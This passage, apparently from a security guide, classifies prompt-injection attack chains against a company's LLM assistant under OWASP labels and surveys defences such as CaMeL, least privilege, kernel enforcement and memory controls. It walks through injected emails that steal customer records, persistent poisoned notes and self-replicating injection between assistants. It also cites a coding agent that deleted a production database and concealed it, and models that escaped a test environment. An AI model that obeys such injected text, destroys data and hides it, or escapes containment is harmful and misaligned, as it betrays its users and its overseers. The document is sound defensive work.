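OWASP's description of the confused deputy is also difficult to apply to indirect injection. *Agentic AI* describes an agent that has higher privileges than its user and is tricked into acting beyond what the user may do. In an indirect injection, the clerk may have every permission the assistant has, while the supplier who wrote the email does not. Checking the clerk's authorization, as OWASP recommends, would then find nothing wrong. ASI03 fits when the agent has inherited credentials it should not hold. If the agent misuses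 only its ordinary tools, ASI02 is the better label.

### Self-replication and rogue agents

Among the summaries of the ten agentic entries, self-replication appears under ASI10. Sotiropoulos's slide says that compromised or malicious agents may "collude, self-replicate, or hijack workflows". The slide is marked "Release Candidate" and calls ASI06 "Memory & Context Injection", although the published name is "Memory & Context Poisoning". Another slide calls ASI01 "Agent Behavior Hijack" instead of "Agent Goal Hijack". A reviewer should use the published names. OWASP's published definition of ASI10 also mentions self-replication, as reproduced in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*.

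In ASI10, self-replication means that an agent makes copies of itself, whereas a self-replicating injection gets its text copied without adding any agents. An email assistant that quotes a hostile message in its replies has not created another assistant, and it may not be pursuing a hidden goal of its own. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that prompt injection, goal hijack or a compromised supplier may start the process, but that the agent's later conduct makes it rogue. OWASP's own example, in which a coding agent at Replit deleted a production database and then concealed the deletion, involved no self-copying text.

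Morris II does not fit neatly under one entry. The assistants followed instructions in hostile text (ASI01) retrieved from stored mail (ASI06), and their messages could pass that text on. ASI08 would apply once the text had affected several assistants. ASI10 is the closest entry that covers copying, but using it alone would suggest that the assistants had become malicious, and someone might replace the model when the problem was the shared mailbox. It is clearer to write "self-replicating injection" in the finding and put the OWASP labels after it.

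### How OWASP ranked the 2026 risks

OWASP based the earlier editions of its LLM list on expert judgement alone. For 2026 it also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to process the records and found that 6,639 of them, about 86%, had enough detail to sort.

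The vote received three-quarters of the weight and the incident record one quarter:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

OWASP's calculation probably used scores that reflected how far ahead prompt injection was in the vote. A simple average of each risk's positions in the two rankings would not have put it first. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten by incidents, so its average position would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure had similar positions in both rankings. If it came second in each, its average would be 2, and it would have taken first place. With scores on an invented scale from 0 to 1, a risk with 1.0 in the vote and 0.1 in the incident record gets 0.775, which puts it ahead of a risk with 0.7 in both.

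The incident record carried a quarter of the weight, which was enough to move some risks. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh because it ranked near the top in the incident record, although voters ranked it near the bottom. This was the widest disagreement on the list. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, with support from both the vote and the record.

The votes and the incident record both have weaknesses as evidence. Some voters work for security companies, and a high rank for prompt injection helps anyone who sells a defence against it. In its press release, OWASP (2026) quotes several such companies praising the new edition. The incident record is a useful check on the voters' judgement, but it combines vulnerability databases, which list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, with harm databases, which list events that hurt someone. EchoLeak, with no known victim,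 and a theft that affected thousands of people could each count as one record. A reviewer also can't turn 7,714 records into the chance that the company assistant will have an incident next year without knowing how many applications were in use.

### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes prompt injection's low count to what it calls a defence effect. Security teams work hard to stop injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", according to the document as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. On this view, the public count understates the danger because it omits attacks that defences have stopped.

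Claude Fable 5.1's low attack success rates on Gray Swan's shared benchmark suggest that defences stop some attacks. But most other companies' models did far worse, and few OpenClaw owners seem to use even a sandbox. If careful teams' defences were the only reason for so few incidents, the many less careful teams should still be having plenty of them.

Another explanation is that the databases record the effect of an attack rather than its cause. Someone who reports a leak knows that customer data got out, but may never learn that a sentence in an email started it. A classifier could reasonably label that report sensitive information disclosure. If an agent deleted files, it would choose excessive agency, which OWASP defines as applying regardless of what made the model misbehave. Prompt injection is the only entry near the top of the list that names a way of starting an attack, so giving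 each record a single label could undercount it the most.

OWASP's own examples show how a label can hide an injection. In the launch announcement for the agentic list, at least four of the named incidents appear to have begun with outside text that an agent read: an email in EchoLeak, an issue in the GitHub case, a document in the Gemini case and a web page in the AutoGPT case. The announcement puts them under four different entries, and only EchoLeak is under goal hijack (ASI01), so a count of ASI01 labels would find only one of the four. These are a few chosen examples from the other list, so they don't show how often this happened among the 6,639 records.

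Records may also be missing. Many successful attacks in the tests by Lee and colleagues left no sign in the agent's reply, and users won't report attacks they don't notice. Vendors may not treat a fooled model as a vulnerability. OpenAI, for example, first closed Rehberger's report about false memories as a safety issue. In the GrafanaGhost dispute, the two companies agreed only on the fault in the image display, so a database entry based on that agreement would describe improper output handling. Or perhaps few criminals have tried these attacks, which would fit the web studies by Google and Forcepoint.

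OWASP could test the labelling explanation by relabelling the records that have enough detail, giving each one every label that applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 records carry the prompt injection label and 3,000 carry the labels for disclosure or excessive agency. If 15% of those 3,000 began with injected text, the recount would add 450 cases and more than triple the prompt injection total. If it added almost none, the defence effect would look more plausible, especially if companies' logs also showed many blocked attempts. The 1,075 records that lacked detail need a separate review, because the missing detail may include the cause.

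Until someone does that recount, the labelling explanation has more direct support, though both explanations may be partly right. In either case, the count understates the risk, as OWASP concludes. Low counts do not show that the defences are working, although Invicti concludes that they do. A company that accepted Invicti's conclusion could take its own lack of recorded injections as proof that its filter works, when it may have classified the injections as data leaks.

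### Classifying one chain

The chain below combines several of the company assistant's weaknesses. A supplier's email contains an injected instruction to collect customer records, and the assistant saves the instruction in its notes. Each label refers to the 2026 LLM list or the December 2025 agentic list.

| Step | LLM list, 2026 | Agentic list, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk asks for a summary of the email, and the model follows the instruction in it | LLM01:2026, prompt injection | ASI01, goal hijack |
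| The assistant saves the instruction as a note | LLM01:2026, made worse by persistent memory | ASI06, memory and context poisoning |
| A week later, a session about a delivery loads the note, and the assistant searches for customer records that the task does not need | LLM03:2026, excessive permissions | ASI02, tool misuse |
| The assistant mails the records to an outside address without approval | LLM03:2026, excessive autonomy, and LLM02:2026, disclosure | ASI02, tool misuse |
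| The assistant copies the instruction into a message to a colleague, whose own assistant follows it | LLM01:2026, for the second assistant | ASI01 for the second assistant; ASI10 is the nearest entry for the copying |
| More assistants read the copied text and send out records | LLM01:2026, LLM02:2026 and LLM03:2026, for each assistant | ASI08, cascading failures, in addition to the labels above |

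The note could also go under LLM05:2026, because OWASP's definition of poisoning includes data that an application reuses. LLM01:2026 fits better because the note contains an instruction for the assistant. If the assistant had saved a false delivery date instead, LLM05:2026 would fit better. ASI06 covers both, so a finding with that label should state whether the stored text is an instruction or a false fact.

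ASI07 is not in the table because the colleague's assistant received a genuine message from a genuine account. It would belong there if an outsider had forged the message, or if the company had promised that assistants would check one another's requests and they had failed to do so. ASI08 appears only in the last row, where the number of affected assistants is growing. If the chain had ended when the first assistant mailed out the records, ASI08 would not belong in the finding.

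If the records had leaked through an image URL in the assistant's reply, that step would fall under both LLM10:2026 and LLM02:2026. The finding would then go to whoever maintains the chat window, who might otherwise assume that the model's supplier is responsible for an injection problem.

Readers need the matching edition to look up these labels, because the same number can refer to different risks. For example, LLM03 was supply chain in the 2025 list and training data poisoning in the 2023 list. A company using the 2025 numbers would write LLM01:2025 for the injection, LLM05:2025 for the picture, and LLM06:2025 for the excessive permissions and autonomy. The 2026 edition has an appendix that maps its ten entries to nine other frameworks, including the agentic list, so a reviewer can check the pairings in the table against OWASP's own.

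The payment chain gets different labels because it involves no injected instruction. The false account number in the supplier's price list is LLM05:2026, and the assistant's confident answer is LLM07:2026. If the clerk pays because the assistant seemed sure, ASI09 also applies. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI09 with almost the same case, in which an assistant influenced by a poisoned memory entry says that a supplier's payment has passed the policy checks, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. Testing only for LLM01:2026 would not have revealed any problem with the clerk's payment.

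## Limiting the damage when a model is fooled, and cleaning up afterwards

Once a reviewer has traced and labelled a chain, the company has to choose where to break it. Training and classifiers make injections less likely to succeed, but OWASP saw no foolproof way to prevent them inside the model, and attackers who adapt often succeed anyway. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025) describes an October 2025 study in which researchers tuned their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The reported attack success rates for most of the 12 had originally been near zero.

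The controls in this section are designed on the assumption that some injected instruction will succeed, and they are presented in the order of the steps in an attack. Outside text has to reach the model that makes decisions, the model has to choose a harmful tool call, and the application has to carry it out. If the goal is to steal data, the data also has to reach an outsider. For the harm to outlast the session or spread, the injected text has to enter a data store or another agent's context window.

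### Keeping outside text away from the model that decides

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, a design he recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a named variable, which the privileged model can tell the application to display without reading the contents itself.

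*L3M* (2026) describes a very strict version. An agent that sorts bug reports has to determine whether a report concerns a new fault in one component. A program gives the report to a fresh model that has no files and no network access, asks it that one question, and converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", with any unexpected reply counted as "unclear". A hostile report can take over the model and make the answer wrong, but it can affect only which of the three words the agent receives, which limits it to log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per question.

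In AgentSys, a framework by Wen and colleagues, the main agent calls a tool only after declaring which fields it expects back, such as a list of names and email addresses. A worker agent reads the tool output, fills in the fields and returns them. The application then discards the worker's context, so the full tool output never enters the main agent's context. A worker may call further tools, but if a call would change something, another model that sees no raw tool output first compares the call with the user's request and the earlier calls.

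On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys cut the attack success rate from 30.66% to 0.78%, and agents completed about 64% of ordinary tasks with or without it. Isolation alone cut the attack success rate to 2.19%, but task completion fell to 56.10%. The checks without isolation cut the attack success rate to 8.62%. Isolation therefore provided most of the security, and the other parts restored task completion.

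A worker's reply can still carry an attack to the main agent. The main agent accepts any reply that is valid JSON, a common data format, and a text field can contain an attacker's sentence. If that sentence fools the main agent, no further check applies, because the checking model examines only the workers' calls.

### Fixing the plan before reading outside text

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the two-model design with a plan that the privileged model completes before anyone reads outside text. Suppose a clerk asks the company assistant to find the delivery contact in a supplier's last email and send that person a reminder. Following Willison's account, CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

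1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. The program fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns one value of the required type, an email address.
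4. The interpreter records that this address came from the email.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy function checks the recipient and the origin of each value. It allows the call, refuses it or asks the clerk.

In the ordinary agent loop, the model M computes every call from everything it has read so far. In CaMeL, M computes a program π from the task T alone, and the program determines the calls:

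π = M(T), C(t+1) = π(O1, ..., Ot).

The outputs O1 to Ot can still supply values or select one of the program's existing branches, but they cannot add a search for customer records to a program that lacks one.

### Tracking where data came from

A fixed plan doesn't protect the values it uses. A hostile email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program would then send the reminder there. DeepMind's researchers pointed out this weakness in Willison's original design. CaMeL addresses it by tagging each value with capabilities, which record the value's sources and who may read it.

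Tags pass from one value to the next. In simplified form, if the program applies an operation f to values x₁ to xₖ and gets y, then

src(y) = src(f) ∪ src(x₁) ∪ ... ∪ src(xₖ),

where src lists the sources of a value, and src(f) is any outside source that the operation itself reads. The extracted address keeps the supplier's email as a source, however many steps lie between them. A policy for the mail tool might allow an address from the company's own records and ask the clerk about any other. Another policy could refuse to send a customer's file to anyone without permission to read it. The company has to write and maintain these rules, and Willison, who had worked in application security for two decades, was uneasy about any design that requires users to think about security policies.

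CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant call, so a long plan can fail at its last step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, added a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software turns the program into a finite set of states and examines every path through them. One of their rules is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

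AG means "in every state on every path", and "tainted" marks a value derived from an untrusted source. The rule forbids any plan in which outside text could set the recipient or the amount of a payment. When a plan fails, the checker returns the offending path and the privileged model writes a new plan. The method can also require that something eventually happens, such as the agent closing every ticket it opens. It may reject some safe plans because it assumes each loop could repeat any number of times.

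### CaMeL's results and its successors

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. When Wen and colleagues reran it with GPT-4o-mini, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30% of ordinary tasks, compared with 64% without a defence. In another rerun, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). Both reruns appear in papers that promote a rival defence, so the researchers had less reason to adapt CaMeL carefully.

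Part of the difference probably comes from the model that writes the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on multi-step professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so the researchers first documented the format of every tool's output. They also configured no policies, so the 13.4-point drop comes from the fixed plan alone. With policies, refused calls and requests for approval would add to it.

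Some requests cannot fit a fixed plan. If a clerk says "do what this supplier asks", the steps are in the supplier's email, which the planner must not read. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has a related problem, because it normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for the screens the agent might encounter. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo tasks. This approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

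These plans are still vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If a plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement disguised as one can lead the agent to another site without adding a step to the plan. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, but neither check was reliable. Policies are also harder to write for these agents, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

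CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass text to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, all running CaMeL, to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, and a coordinator put the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's words, including an instruction planted in the database, so it emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

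Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries an instruction that cannot depend on any tool output, and the other carries data that the receiving planner cannot read. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These averages understate the second improvement because the benchmark's standard attacks were seldom suited to crossing between agents. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, while the attack on the applicant records succeeded against three protected agents.

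### Least privilege for each tool

If outside text reaches the model that makes decisions, the damage depends on what the application lets that model do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorized. Developers could, for example, split the company assistant's mail tool into three functions: reply to a known contact, write to a colleague, and write to a new address. A session that only summarises mail would receive none of them. The search function could likewise open only the records of the customer the clerk has named.

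*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested this idea on 249 attacked cases from AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, using GPT-4o-mini. Giving the agent only the functions each task needed reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 7%. The fooled model attempted 2,095 calls it had no permission to make, and the operating system refused them all. When a script replaced the model and made every call the attacks required, the restrictions still stopped 73% of the attacks.

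Every attack that got through used functions the task needed. About half sent money to the attacker with the function the agent needed to pay a bill, because the permission didn't specify a recipient. Least privilege therefore works best with rules about function arguments, such as CaMeL's, which can check where the recipient came from.

The 7% is a best case, because Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's own solution to each task. A company that must grant permissions before it knows the task will probably grant more. Without attacks, the restricted agent completed 58% of tasks and the unrestricted one completed 68%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test had only 37 such tasks, so a real loss of that size is possible.

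### Enforcement in the operating system

A flaw in the software that enforces a restriction can let a model get around it. Alhindi cites an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the program that was supposed to be their only way out. The November study instead relies on seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices, and computer-checked proofs show that seL4 enforces its rules. Each agent and tool runs in its own compartment, and an agent can access only what it has an unforgeable permission for. The prototype ran on an emulated computer in a configuration that the proofs don't cover, so it shows that the design works but doesn't yet offer the proven guarantee.

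Few companies could move an existing assistant to seL4. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which attaches to an agent already running on Linux. Argus derives permissions from the user's own words. The agent may read a file the user names, but may change it only if the user asks for a change. Argus pauses risky operations, such as sending data over the network or deleting older files, until it has authorized them. It also marks any process that reads a password file and passes the mark to processes and files that receive data from it, so it can link the steps of a theft spread over several commands.

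When Argus rejects an operation, it blocks that command and lets the agent continue the task. By default, it ends the session after ten such interventions, which limits how many further attempts an injected instruction can cause. Across four models and 126 attack runs, Argus stopped between 61.1% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model, while the agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their usefulness. Argus uses a language model to judge unclear cases, and that model can make mistakes.

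Kashyap and colleagues exclude attacks that use only authorized operations. This matters for the company assistant because a genuine reply and a stolen customer list would both leave through the company's mail server. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly points out that an injected instruction can still send sensitive data in a plausible email if the sandbox permits mail. Operating-system enforcement is probably more useful for coding agents, which run commands and handle files directly.

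### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for a whole design. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, such as human approval. The rule extends the lethal trifecta to cover changes as well as data theft. In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant reads web pages and holds the customer's private details, so a person confirms every booking. An agent may also change properties during a session. For example, it could research on the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The company assistant has all three properties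 whenever a clerk asks it to answer a supplier.

Willison praised the rule, then pointed out a problem in a comment posted as simonw. Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, but that combination can do harm even without private data. For instance, an agent with access to a company's public account could publish a fraudulent notice. A strict reviewer could count that account among the "sensitive systems" in the second property, but the rule would then depend on how the reviewer classifies each system, making it much less simple.

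Checking one agent at a time also misses combinations. Alhindi built a five-agent accounts team in which each agent obeyed the rule. The email agent read outside mail but had no other powers, while the coordinator could change suppliers' bank details but had no access to the mailbox. Text could still pass from the email agent to the coordinator through an invoice agent. To find such paths, let R(U) be the agents that untrusted text can reach, R(P) the agents that private data can reach, and F(a) the set of properties that agent a's functions have. The team breaks the rule if

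there is an agent a in R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(a) includes the power to change state.

In 40 runs with a hostile email, the injected text reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the supplier's bank account seven times. No payment went to the wrong account in the test because the agents had approved each invoice with the old account, but the next payment would have used the new one.

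Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small program that contains no model and returns only an invoice's number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, none of the injected text reached an agent. Based on those runs alone, the true rate could still be as high as about 7.5%, but the program also removes the path that the text had used. This fix suits invoices but not documents that need a model to read them, such as letters of complaint.

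The rule also has a gap because it covers only one session at a time. A saved note can bring a supplier's words into a session that appears to contain no outside text, so a reviewer should count stored text from outsiders as untrustworthy input in every session that loads it.

### Human approval

Under both CaMeL and the Rule of Two, a person decides when software can't. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and DeepMind's researchers list user fatigue among CaMeL's limits. Invariant Labs saw many users choose to allow every tool call. Willison cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jetlagged. These observations suggest that people approve by habit, but none measures how often a person would approve a harmful call.

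Careful checking is difficult when attacks are rare. If a clerk reviews 50 messages a day for 250 working days and one is hostile, the clerk has to catch one message in 12,500. The application should therefore ask for approval only for calls that a policy cannot settle. The approval screen should show facts from the application's records, such as the full address, the files attached and the source of each. A notice such as "This address comes from the supplier's email and differs from our records" is more useful than a summary from the model that may have been fooled.

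A company can measure how well its approval step works by occasionally inserting a harmless test request with a wrong recipient. If clerks approve 40% of these requests, the step reduces the probability of a chain to about 40% of what it would otherwise be. This is useful, but much weaker than a rule that refuses the call every time. Having two agents approve a payment adds less protection than it seems, because the same text may fool both. A second person who checks the account number by telephone provides more independent evidence.

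### Controls against return

Approval at the moment of a tool call comes too late for a note that many sessions have already loaded. RTW-A, the defence by Zha and Wang, checks entries before they become trusted memory. The agent writes to a store of candidates that no session loads automatically. Software outside the model promotes a candidate c only if

Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max.

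A stored entry must have an approved format, source and scope, and its authority and lifetime must stay below fixed limits. For example, the company assistant could store a supplier's name, a delivery weekday and an expiry date, but there would be no field for an instruction to forward invoices. A false weekday would still be accepted and would remain until the entry expired.

Labels for outside text have to carry over to summaries of it. Zha and Wang require this, and they allow only an outside check, such as a validation program or a person's approval, to remove a label. The rule is safe but broad, since an assistant that reads a lot of mail would soon label almost everything it wrote. Summarising the clerk's messages separately from suppliers' mail would keep more of the text unlabelled. A program can also inspect a labelled file and return only an error code, so the model never reads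 the file's text.

### Controls against spread

Authenticating messages prevents an outsider from posing as another agent. The sender typically computes a digital signature from the message and a secret key, and the recipient checks it with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed those exact words, but not why the sender wrote them or whether a supplier's email influenced them. A fooled assistant still has its real key, so it signs an injected instruction like any other message.

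In the accounts team, the seL4 kernel identified the agent behind every tool call. Only pairs of agents that were meant to work together had a link, and no other agent could write to it. The injected text still reached the coordinator because genuine agents passed it on. Authentication still stops forged messages and helps with investigating incidents, but the recipient also needs a defence against hostile content from genuine senders, such as multi-CaMeL's separate channels or messages with a few fixed fields.

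Rate limits reduce the number of agents that one affected assistant can reach, but the company also needs to limit how long that assistant keeps running. Suppose an assistant may write to five new recipients a day, half of their assistants read the message, and 20% of those pass it on. With these invented figures, each affected assistant causes 5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 new cases a day. If it runs for ten days, it causes five new cases, and the outbreak grows. To keep the average below one new case per affected assistant, the company would have to stop each one in less than two days. A cap on the number of customer records per session would limit theft in a similar way.

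Separating groups of agents can limit the spread of injected text even if messages still flow in one direction. In the earlier example of office assistants and purchasing agents, injected text spread back and forth between the groups with a growth factor of 1.1. If purchasing agents could return only fixed status codes to office assistants, the rate in that direction would be zero and the factor would fall to 0.5. Office assistants could still send orders, but they would no longer receive free-text explanations of why an order was late.

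### Responding to an incident

When someone finds a harmful action, the company should first stop the affected assistants from sending messages, changing records or running scheduled tasks. It should save their context windows, notes and pending calls before restarting them, because a restart may discard this evidence. In Alhindi's accounts team, a supervisor program can stop one agent while the others continue. Without such a control, a company might have to choose between shutting down every assistant and leaving the affected one running.

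Investigators then need to find the source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do, and describes a run as a graph that links documents, tool calls, memory entries, messages and actions. An investigator can follow the links backwards from a suspicious email to the session that sent it and the texts that session had read, or forwards from a hostile text to the notes, summaries and messages it may have influenced.

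Wang and colleagues distinguish records of what influenced an action from records of what supports a claim. A false memory can cause an action without supporting anything in the answer. If the company assistant logged only the documents it cited, the log would probably omit the hostile email that caused the theft. The application should record everything that entered the context window, with its source and time, along with the full arguments of each tool call.

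Such a log can mark too much as suspect, because everything the model wrote after reading the email may depend on it. Investigators can rerun the decision without the email, using copies of the tools that have no outside effect. If the harmful call disappears in repeated runs, the email probably caused it. Operating-system records help when an agent's own account is incomplete. For example, the alerts in *AgentSpy* (2026) can show which process opened a private key, the command that started that process and the folder it ran in.

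The log also has to be out of the agent's reach. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) says that audit logs need protection from unauthorized changes and from disclosing sensitive material. One common method stores with each record eᵢ a short code computed from the record and the previous code:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Changing an old record changes every later code, so a company can detect the change if it keeps the latest code somewhere else. Wang and colleagues found few reports of records protected this way, and none of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the complete chain from source to action. A company should therefore rehearse an investigation by planting a harmless sentence before it relies on its logs.

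Cleaning up means removing the hostile text and everything that may derive from it, including notes, summaries, task lists, edited documents and copies in the search index. A text search will miss paraphrases, so it is safer to restore the notes from a version saved before the assistant first read the hostile text, though this also discards useful notes made since. Afterwards, the investigator should start a new session on the same subject and check that nothing from the incident enters its context window.

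The company should also revoke every credential that the affected session could read or pass on, because stopping the assistant doesn't cancel a key that an outsider has copied. The replacements should carry fewer permissions. The company can then use mail logs to find who received messages, warn them, and ask whether their assistants saved or forwarded the text. Staff should compare bank details and other important records with a trusted copy, since the accounts team had changed suppliers' details while its payments still looked normal. The assistant should resume only after the company has closed the route that the attack used, because another copy of the email could restart the attack.

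### The company assistant, redesigned

The redesign borrows from CaMeL and the repaired accounts team. A planner receives only the clerk's request and tool descriptions that the company wrote. A reader without tools handles letters and documents, and a parser without a model handles invoices. Software between them tracks the source of each value and applies the policies. The table covers the six chains traced earlier and two more that involve stored and copied text.

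| Chain | What ends it | What the company loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data stolen by mail | The email cannot add steps to the plan, and the mail tool refuses to send records to unknown addresses | Automatic replies with records to new contacts | A clerk approves a hostile address |
| Customer data stolen through the display | The chat window loads no outside pictures and has no clickable links | Pictures and quick access to web pages | A clerk copies a planted address into a browser |
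| Mail stolen through the search tool | The company runs the search itself and writes the tool's description | The vendor's hosted service and its updates | A search still returns a hostile document |
| Fraudulent message to a customer | A support ticket cannot add a message to the plan, and text drawn from tickets needs approval | Unattended replies based on tickets | A clerk approves a false statement |
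| Misdirected payment | The payment system takes account numbers only from records that staff have checked | Same-day payment to a new account | The assistant still displays the false number |
| Lost notes | The assistant can add notes but cannot overwrite them | Automatic tidying of old notes | Outdated notes accumulate until they expire |
| Stored instruction that returns a week later | Notes have fixed fields and expiry dates | Free-form notes about preferences and past work | A false delivery day stays until it expires |
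| Instruction copied to a colleague's assistant | Assistants exchange only fixed fields | Free-text requests between assistants | A person forwards the text and asks an assistant to follow it |

The assistant can still summarise letters, answer questions from the handbook, and send reminders to known contacts. The largest loss is that a clerk can no longer ask it to deal with whatever a supplier wants. The clerk would have to read the summary and then ask for each action. If the clerk pasted part of the summary into a request, the planner would treat the supplier's words as the clerk's, and the separation would fail. The chat window should instead let the clerk refer to "the address in this letter", so that the software keeps a record of where the address came from.

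The company can make these changes in stages. Blocking external images and requiring approval for unknown recipients would hinder both routes for stealing customer records, without requiring a new planner. Checking account numbers against staff records would protect payments even when no injection is involved. Separating the planner from the reader takes much more work. Before committing to it, the company should run its ordinary tasks through a trial version and count how many the assistant can no longer finish.
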